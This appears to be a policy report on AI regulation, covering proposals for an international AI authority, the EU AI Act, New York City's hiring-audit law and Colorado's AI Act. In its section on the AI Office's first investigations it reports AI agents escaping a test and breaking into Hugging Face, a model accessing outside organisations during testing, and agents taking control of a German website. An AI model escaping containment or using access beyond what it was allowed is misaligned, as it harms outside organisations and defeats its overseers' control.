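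None of these bodies can make a developer submit a model for testing, open a data centre to inspectors, delay a release or compensate a victim, or make a government pass a law. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Nighat Dad, who has served on the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN concentrate on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. That would need much less power than licensing.

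### Would states undercut one another?

The argument for an authority with real powers has three premises:

1. AI developed in one country can do serious harm in others.
2. A country with strict rules loses business to a country with lax ones, so governments are tempted to loosen their rules.
3. Only a common authority can stop them.

There is good evidence that some harms from AI can cross borders. Hackers can attack targets in other countries, and someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI helped to design it. But biased hiring software mostly harms people where the employer uses it. Trager and colleagues accept that societies differ, and want common minimum standards only for risks that all states share, such as threats to public safety.

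The second premise, Trager and colleagues' fear that states will weaken their rules to help their own companies, is less secure. Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026 is consistent with that fear. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", would stay ahead, and would not "stifle growth", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). But a large market can also raise standards. Apple, Google and other companies adopted the European Union's privacy rules to keep their European customers, and the rules influenced company policies and national regulation in at least 120 countries. Altman also told the Security Council that OpenAI was not "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down. If that is true of companies, the pressure on governments may also be weaker than the argument assumes.

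A made-up example with two countries, A and B, shows how the trap works. Each chooses strict or lax rules for AI.

- Strict rules cost a country *c* = $2 billion in compliance.
- If only one country is lax, business worth *b* = $3 billion moves there from the other.
- Each lax country causes expected damage of *h* = $4 billion to itself and the same amount to its neighbour.

The results, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

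| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A −2, B −2 | A −9, B −1 |
| **A is lax** | A −1, B −9 | A −8, B −8 |

A does better by being lax whether B is strict (−1 instead of −2) or lax (−8 instead of −9). B reasons the same way, so both end up at −8, although both would have preferred −2.

The trap exists only when two conditions hold. First, *h* must be less than *b* + *c*, here $5 billion, so that a lax country gains more in business and compliance savings than it loses from the damage it does to itself. Second, 2*h* must be greater than *c*, so that both countries are worse off when both are lax than when both are strict. If *h* were $6 billion, each government would choose strict rules without any agency, to protect its own people.

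In the MIRI proposal, Scher and colleagues expect leaders to support a halt once they understand the danger, which implies that governments currently underestimate *h*. A leader who believed them would have little reason to build superintelligence, but would want to check that nobody else was building it. But a leader who thought the winner of the race would dominate the world would estimate *b* to be very high. Much of the disagreement about a treaty is about the sizes of *h* and *b*.

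The third premise is too strong. Suppose A stays strict and bars some of B's products, at a cost to B of $2 billion. Being lax now leaves B at −3, so B prefers to stay strict and get −2. A's own trade law is enough to keep B strict, without a world authority. This arrangement is hard to start, because if both countries are lax, neither imposes the penalty, and A would go from −8 to −9 by becoming strict alone. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with perhaps just a few major players whose markets others cannot afford to lose. States would still need a trustworthy way to find out who is being lax, which an agency could provide.

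### American reluctance, delay and central mistakes

In the same speech, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme." More than 20 mostly European leaders had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, without support from the United States or China (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). According to the UN's Scientific Panel, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15 percent. An agency that neither country joined would oversee about a tenth of that computing power.

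OpenAI proposes that the United States lead. Trager and colleagues would start with willing countries and use trade to persuade the rest. That might work on a country that needs to sell to Europe, but it is harder to use against the United States, the main supplier of frontier models, because Europe would have to turn away goods made with American AI and do without much of the technology itself. President Emmanuel Macron of France has made the narrower suggestion that market access depend on agreeing to the Paris Call for AI Security, a set of principles that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed.

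Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. They also explain why neither the United States nor China wants to stop first. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

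Even willing governments move slowly. The UN can next review the powers of the panel and the Dialogue only in 2027 or 2028, according to Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both and spoke to Stokel-Walker. The Scientific Panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would be able to handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long after the ten months between the Dialogue's two sessions.

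Certification could be quicker than a treaty because each state can pass its own import rules. In 2023, Trager and colleagues called for a summit to start the process and for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. No such organisation exists. Chips become harder to track the longer governments wait, because they spread to more places each year.

A global regulator's mistakes could also affect every country at once. If one national regulator approves a dangerous model or bans a useful one, other countries can see the result and avoid the same mistake. A single licensing body would remove that comparison. It would also give spies one place to look for every developer's secrets, and a government that gained control of it could use it against rivals. Altman warned in New Delhi that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, and a badly designed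 agency might centralise power similarly.

Certification is the design least exposed to this, because national regulators remain in place and the common standard is only a minimum. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, for example, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport the plane had left, and it did not need the international aviation organisation's permission.

Scher and colleagues cannot give the same reply, because their proposed halt works only if it applies everywhere. They concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose narrow authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Their main reply is that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and ordinary national law could not restrain whoever built it.

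### Who gains from a licence

Critics suspect that large AI companies ask for regulation because it would keep out smaller ones. If the tests, security and lawyers needed for a licence cost $20 million, they would add 1 percent to the cost of a large developer's $2 billion training run, but 50 percent to the cost of a start-up's $40 million run.

OpenAI's 2023 proposal addressed this by exempting companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. Belfield also argues that frontier rules would apply to only five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the total cost. While the threshold stays high, the start-up in the example pays nothing. But regulators may have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. A new company that reaches the frontier would also need approval under standards that its established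 rivals had helped to write.

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern". They point to the Forest Stewardship Council as one way to limit companies' influence. The council certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power. Altman's forum has a more basic conflict of interest, because countries would join to keep buying from the companies the forum was supposed to govern.

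The MIRI treaty would protect incumbents in another way, because people could keep using existing models but nobody could train a new one to rival the best of them. The treaty seems unlikely to be meant to benefit incumbents, though, since it would also stop them from training successors, and MIRI does not sell AI.

The companies' conduct gives some grounds for suspicion. Oweke says they call on governments to act together but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Still, a rule can be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons. Trager and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American manufacturers seem to have supported it partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the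 same restrictions.

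## The European Union's AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) was the first comprehensive law on AI, and it is the largest trial so far of regulation by use case. It applies in all 27 EU member states, and foreign companies have to comply if they sell an AI system there or if somebody there uses the system's output. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages, and the EU has since postponed some of the most important ones.

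Most of the duties fall on the "provider", a term that covers both developers and product builders. Deployers have fewer duties.

### Four levels of risk

The Act's top tier is a short list of banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and software that reads emotions at work or school for purposes other than medicine or safety. These bans have applied since February 2025.

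High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy obligations. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that already needs an independent check, such as many medical devices, or because its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. Colorado later wrote a similar high-risk category into its AI law.

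Below these are systems that require only disclosure, such as chatbots and deepfake tools. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, is subject to almost no rules.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. A company can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each result. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks in a listed area, such as sorting files by type, but never a system that profiles people.

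### One language model in four uses

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to product builders.

A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act. When the rules take effect, its builder will have to look for ways the tool could harm applicants, check its data for bias, write technical documentation, record what the tool does, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The builder will then assess its own compliance and register the tool in an EU database. No outside body has to approve the tool, because biometric systems are the only ones among the eight listed areas that can need an independent assessment. An employer that buys the tool will have to follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and staff that it is in use. A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation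 of AI's role in the decision.

The model's developer has to give the builder enough information and technical access to comply. If the employer pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking instead of using the specialist tool, it changes the chatbot's purpose. It then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the builder's duties. The company behind the chatbot has to help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave a small employer with duties it has little ability to carry out.

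A phone company uses the same model to answer customers' questions. Whoever built the chatbot has to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The phone company itself has almost no obligations. If it also used software to detect anger in callers' voices, it would have to tell the callers, and the Act would classify that software as high-risk.

Some rules apply even to a harmless use of the model, such as a publisher using it to help write a novel. The publisher does not have to label the text, because deployers must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. But the company that supplies the writing tool must put a machine-readable mark in the text it generates, unless the tool only makes minor edits.

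Finally, a city might score residents on their behaviour over several years and refuse housing to those who have returned library books late. This would be banned social scoring, because the city would be punishing people in a setting unrelated to what they did. A builder that sold the city a system for this purpose would also break the law.

| Use | Model developer | Product builder | Deployer |
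|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | General model duties, help for the builder | Full high-risk duties | Oversight, logs, notice to applicants and staff |
| Customer chat | General model duties | Disclosure, marking of text | Almost none |
| Fiction | General model duties | Marking of text | Almost none |
| Social scoring | General model duties | May not sell it | May not use it |

The model developer's duties hardly change from row to row because they come from a separate chapter that was not in the Act's first draft. Sun and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a modification changes the model or only the system, which can also make the Act's two kinds of provider hard to tell apart.

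### How ChatGPT upset the draft

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it assumed that every AI system would have an intended purpose. A language model has no definite purpose until someone builds a product with it or types a request. Under the draft, its developer might have had no obligations, even though only the developer could correct many of the model's faults.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the draft. It wanted to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use, but left the details for later. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 and proposed putting duties directly on the developers of what it called foundation models.

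France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. In a joint paper they argued that the danger lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany had start-ups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which hoped to compete with OpenAI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Macron's open lobbying for exemptions that would help Mistral.

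The three governments had an interest in regulating only applications, but they also had a good argument for it, which Andrew Ng and the British government have made too. But under such a law, a small European company that built a hiring tool would be responsible for faults in an American model it could not inspect. Protecting Mistral this way would also have shifted the burden to its customers.

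After three days of talks, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They kept the use categories and added a chapter on general-purpose models, so the Act combines use-case regulation with developer-based regulation. In *A global AI rulebook?*, Bertuzzi, Hersey and Miller (2024) call the deal rushed and note that several vital provisions still needed clarifying.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

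Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give product builders the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of serious damage across the EU from the most capable models.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models also have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused.

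Chun and colleagues report that the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations was a compromise between factions that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. A developer would need about 3,200 standard 2024 chips for 90 days to reach it. GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold but would have been well below one of 10²⁶. American rules for frontier developers also use compute thresholds.

DeepSeek-R1 falls below the EU's threshold, although it competed with models that cost far more to train. The threshold is only a presumption, however. The Commission can designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. This makes the threshold less crude than a fixed limit, but the Commission has to notice a smaller model before designating it, and designation takes work.

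A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For GPT-4 that would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than an ordinary product builder uses.

### Fines and enforcers

The maximum fines are as follows. Except for small companies, the higher of the two amounts applies.

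| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A banned practice | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent |
| Misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1 percent |

The maximum fine for failing to assess systemic risk is 3 percent of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with €300 million in turnover, the limit would be €15 million, because 3 percent would be only €9 million.

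The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the chapter on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised most products that a developer builds on its own model. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a hiring tool that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model. For the products it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and demand access to the system.

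The national half of this arrangement was not ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. The deadline had been August 2025. The AI Office has limits too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

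### The first investigations

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the general-purpose chapter by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

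By then the office had a difficult case. In the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In September the Commission also began looking into an earlier incident, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. This time OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

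Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and requested more from both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not fined either company over the incidents.

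The Act may not apply to these escapes, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the AI Office can punish a company for something that happened during a test, though the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the general-purpose chapter has the same gap as the use categories. Both depend on a product reaching customers, and an agent that attacks another company from inside a laboratory does harm before that happens.

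### A delay and a new ban

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems less than a month before the first of them were due to apply. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the duties for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The official reason is that the supporting rules were not ready. The Act requires a hiring tool to be accurate and its data to be suitable, but leaves standards bodies to work out what this means in practice. The standards were late, and so were many national authorities. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what would satisfy an inspector.

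For some products the delay will last longer than sixteen months. A builder that sells one copy of a hiring tool before the new date can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Builders therefore have an incentive to launch early and change little. Avoiding significant changes may be hard if the tool uses a language model, since developers replace their models often and a new model could count as a significant change. Until the requirements apply, discrimination and data protection law still protect applicants.

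The same amendment added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material and on "nudification" apps, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image without consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, and neither was in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Early in 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, and legislators wrote a ban within months.

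A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system for making such images. It also breaks them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An image generator sold for advertising could therefore be illegal because of what it can do, even if its maker never meant it to undress anyone. An advertising agency that used the generator only for advertisements would not break the rules. The Act does not treat private users as deployers, so it does not apply to somebody who makes such an image for private reasons, though criminal law may still apply.

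A legislature can ban a use quickly when the harm is obvious and few people will defend it. Hiring software is harder to regulate because the EU wants companies to keep using it, but safely. Somebody has to decide how much bias is too much and how to measure it, and thousands of companies in 27 countries have to comply. Even the new ban, though quick, came after the apps had spread and harmed people, and a list of uses can include only those that somebody has thought of. Legislators partly gave up on intended purpose as the test when they made the provider responsible for foreseeable results.

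The delay is weaker evidence against use-case rules than it looks, because late standards could hold up any technical law. Still, the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, even though their code of practice was a few months late. Those duties apply to far fewer companies than the use-case rules do, and a single body enforces them.

### What the Act might cost

Nobody can measure the cost of the high-risk duties yet because they do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the Omnibus that the burden of the Act was heavier than expected, but gave no figure. The available estimates are forecasts from 2021, before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose AI.

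In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company with an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop would pay about €29,000, or 17 percent of that cost, to meet the main high-risk requirements if it had been doing none of the work already. A company without a quality management system might need another €193,000 to €330,000 to create one. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of the main requirements at only €6,000 to €7,000, about 4 percent, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

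In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) used such figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. Some of the researchers behind the Commission's study objected that the 17 percent was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps 5 to 15 percent of the total. If a tenth of spending goes to high-risk systems, an extra cost of 17 percent on that tenth raises total spending by 1.7 percent. But a company whose only product is a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, would bear the extra cost on all its spending.

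Delayed launches are easier to observe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but to the EU only in July. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe about eighteen months after its American launch.

None of these delays is good evidence against the AI Act. Data protection law held up Bard and Meta AI, and Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Companies also have other reasons to launch in one country first, such as needing to support more languages, and they benefit from blaming a law they want changed. The Bard delay also had a benefit, because Google gave users more information and control after the Irish regulator raised concerns.

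### Evidence from the privacy law

The best measurements concern an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The missing new apps may matter more than the ones that left, because nobody can predict which apps will become popular, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

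The effects are large, but the study mainly compares one store before and after the law. Anything else that changed in 2018, such as Google's own rules for apps, could explain part of the fall. The estimate of consumers' losses also excludes their gains in privacy.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares how investment changed in young European and American technology companies. After GDPR took effect, Europe had 17.6 percent fewer deals a week than the comparison predicted, and the average deal was 39.6 percent smaller.

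This method removes changes that affected both places equally, but it can exaggerate the worldwide loss of deals. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals, and the law causes investors to move nine of them from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 91 and the United States 109. The gap is 18, twice the number Europe lost, but the total is still 200. The study also covers only the first months, when investors knew least about how regulators would behave.

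Some effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) faded. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, including Google and Facebook, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018.

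Other effects lasted longer. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company to compare European businesses with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European businesses stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing. This may be the most relevant result for AI, which needs a lot of both. But the law was partly meant to reduce data use, so not all of the reduction is a loss.

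### Would the AI Act do the same?

The two laws affect different companies. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, including a student with a free app and no lawyer, who may give up over even a small cost. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a limited set of uses and on a few developers that spend billions. A study of small apps is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI will train another model.

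The GDPR comparison may be more relevant to the small builder of a hiring tool, who faces a fixed cost before earning anything. The Omnibus eases this somewhat by simplifying documentation for small and medium-sized companies. But the GDPR threatened the income of apps that relied on targeted advertising, whereas the AI Act mostly adds testing and paperwork to products that customers pay for.

The cost could still be higher than the privacy studies suggest. AI companies have to obey the AI Act as well as privacy law, and the Act is less settled. Standards are still missing, and its main dates have already moved once. Investors may dislike that uncertainty more than the duties. But employers may be more willing to buy a hiring tool that meets a known standard, and none of these studies could detect that gain.

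## New York City's hiring law and Colorado's repealed AI Act

The EU has postponed its rules for hiring software until December 2027, so New York City's rules have been in effect the longest. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect.

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats men and women and different racial groups. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for a different process, but Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that the employer can refuse unless another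 law, such as disability law, requires one.

### How an audit measures bias

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by that of the group with the highest share.

Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men and 63 of 300 women.

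- Men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30 percent
- Women: 63 ÷ 300 = 21 percent
- Impact ratio for women: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool in the example would have had to select 72 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply fully. However, a rejected woman might use the figure to sue under ordinary discrimination law.

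The ratio can also be much less precise than it looks. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. This happened in 83 percent of the audits. If *x* applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true selection rate for women would be somewhere between

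63 ÷ (300 + *x*) and (63 + *x*) ÷ (300 + *x*).

With 60 such applicants, the rate could be anywhere from 17.5 to 34.2 percent, and the impact ratio from 0.58 to 1.14. The tool might strongly disadvantage women or slightly favour them. If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues admit is unlikely, 70 percent of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

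Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real people.

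### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues report that the students found 18 audits and 13 notices, and that only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

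These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use a hiring tool, or might use one that the law does not cover. It might also send its notice directly to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. But it might never have heard of the law, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

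In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later sample, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The two results are compatible, because each audit gives ratios for many groups and needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53 percent. But the first result alone makes hiring tools look fairer than the second does.

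An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit would help the plaintiff. Until recently, the city was also not very likely to catch an employer that hid its result.

### Why the city found so little

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review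 of 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, such as training its staff and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and better complaint handling will not solve this more basic problem.

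Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies rent the same ranking tool. The first gives the ranking 60 percent of the weight in its decisions, so it needs an audit. The second gives 30 percent to the ranking, 35 percent to experience and 35 percent to a written test, so it needs no audit, even though the software may be marking down the same people. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer that considers itself exempt.

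Language models may make the law easier to avoid. The rules cover simplified outputs such as scores, tags and rankings. An employer that asks a chatbot for a paragraph about each applicant instead of a score might argue that it is not using a covered tool, even if the recruiter does whatever the paragraph suggests.

Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the employer's discretion, but it would also require audits for tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. They also want a public repository for audits and suggest a minimum impact ratio.

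New York City's hiring law has had some effect. One employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether that helped applicants, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for human recruiters.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, went much further. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes it as the broadest state law on how businesses use AI in "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The Act classified AI systems used for these decisions as high-risk.

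Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such systems from discriminating. Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, under which a company is at fault if it fails to take precautions that a sensible company in its position would take. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management policy and a yearly impact assessment, a written analysis of how a system might harm people and what the company is doing about it. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes these duties as close in spirit to the EU's.

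If a law like New York's applied to lending, a bank whose loan software had an impact ratio of 0.70 for women could publish the number and keep using the software. Under Colorado's Act, the bank would probably have had to find out why women did worse, and either change the software or be ready to justify it. That would have protected applicants better, but the bank could not have known in advance how much care a court would consider reasonable.

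The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators who wanted to revise it could agree only to delay it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). At a special session in August 2025, they moved the date to 30 June 2026. In March 2026, a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis published a draft replacement.

### xAI goes to court

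On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the Act. xAI's main argument was that the Act violated its right to free speech by making it change the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to suit the state's opinions, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). It also argued that the Act was too vague, that it regulated companies outside Colorado, and that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by banning discrimination but exempting efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

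The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports, and part of a wider federal effort to override such laws. The department argued that deployers would avoid liability by adjusting their systems until every group did equally well, and that this would itself be discrimination.

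This is a reasonable worry about any law that makes companies look at group outcomes. An employer can raise a ratio of 0.70 by adding points to women's scores, which may be illegal. But it may also find that the tool penalises career breaks irrelevant to the job, and remove that penalty for everyone. The duty of reasonable care did not obviously require employers to add points to women's scores. xAI's speech argument also seems stronger for a chatbot's answers than for a hidden score that helps a landlord choose a tenant.

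No court has decided any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides wanted. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which is unusually favorable to companies. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after that ruling. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days to file its request after Weiser adopts final rules for that law.

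If he adopted them on 15 December 2026, for example, xAI could wait until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 April, Weiser could not act against companies for anything they did up to 15 April, three and a half months after the replacement takes effect.

### Thirteen days to a new law

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 Act was due to take effect. The Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, who had championed the 2024 Act, called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026).

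The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The comparison below draws mostly on the Colorado General Assembly's own summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| | 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems used in consequential decisions | Tools that process personal data and "materially influence" consequential decisions |
| Developers | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, among other duties | Documentation of uses, training data and limitations, and notice of important updates |
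| Deployers | Reasonable care, a risk policy and yearly impact assessments, among other duties | Notice, an explanation after a bad outcome, correction of data, human review |
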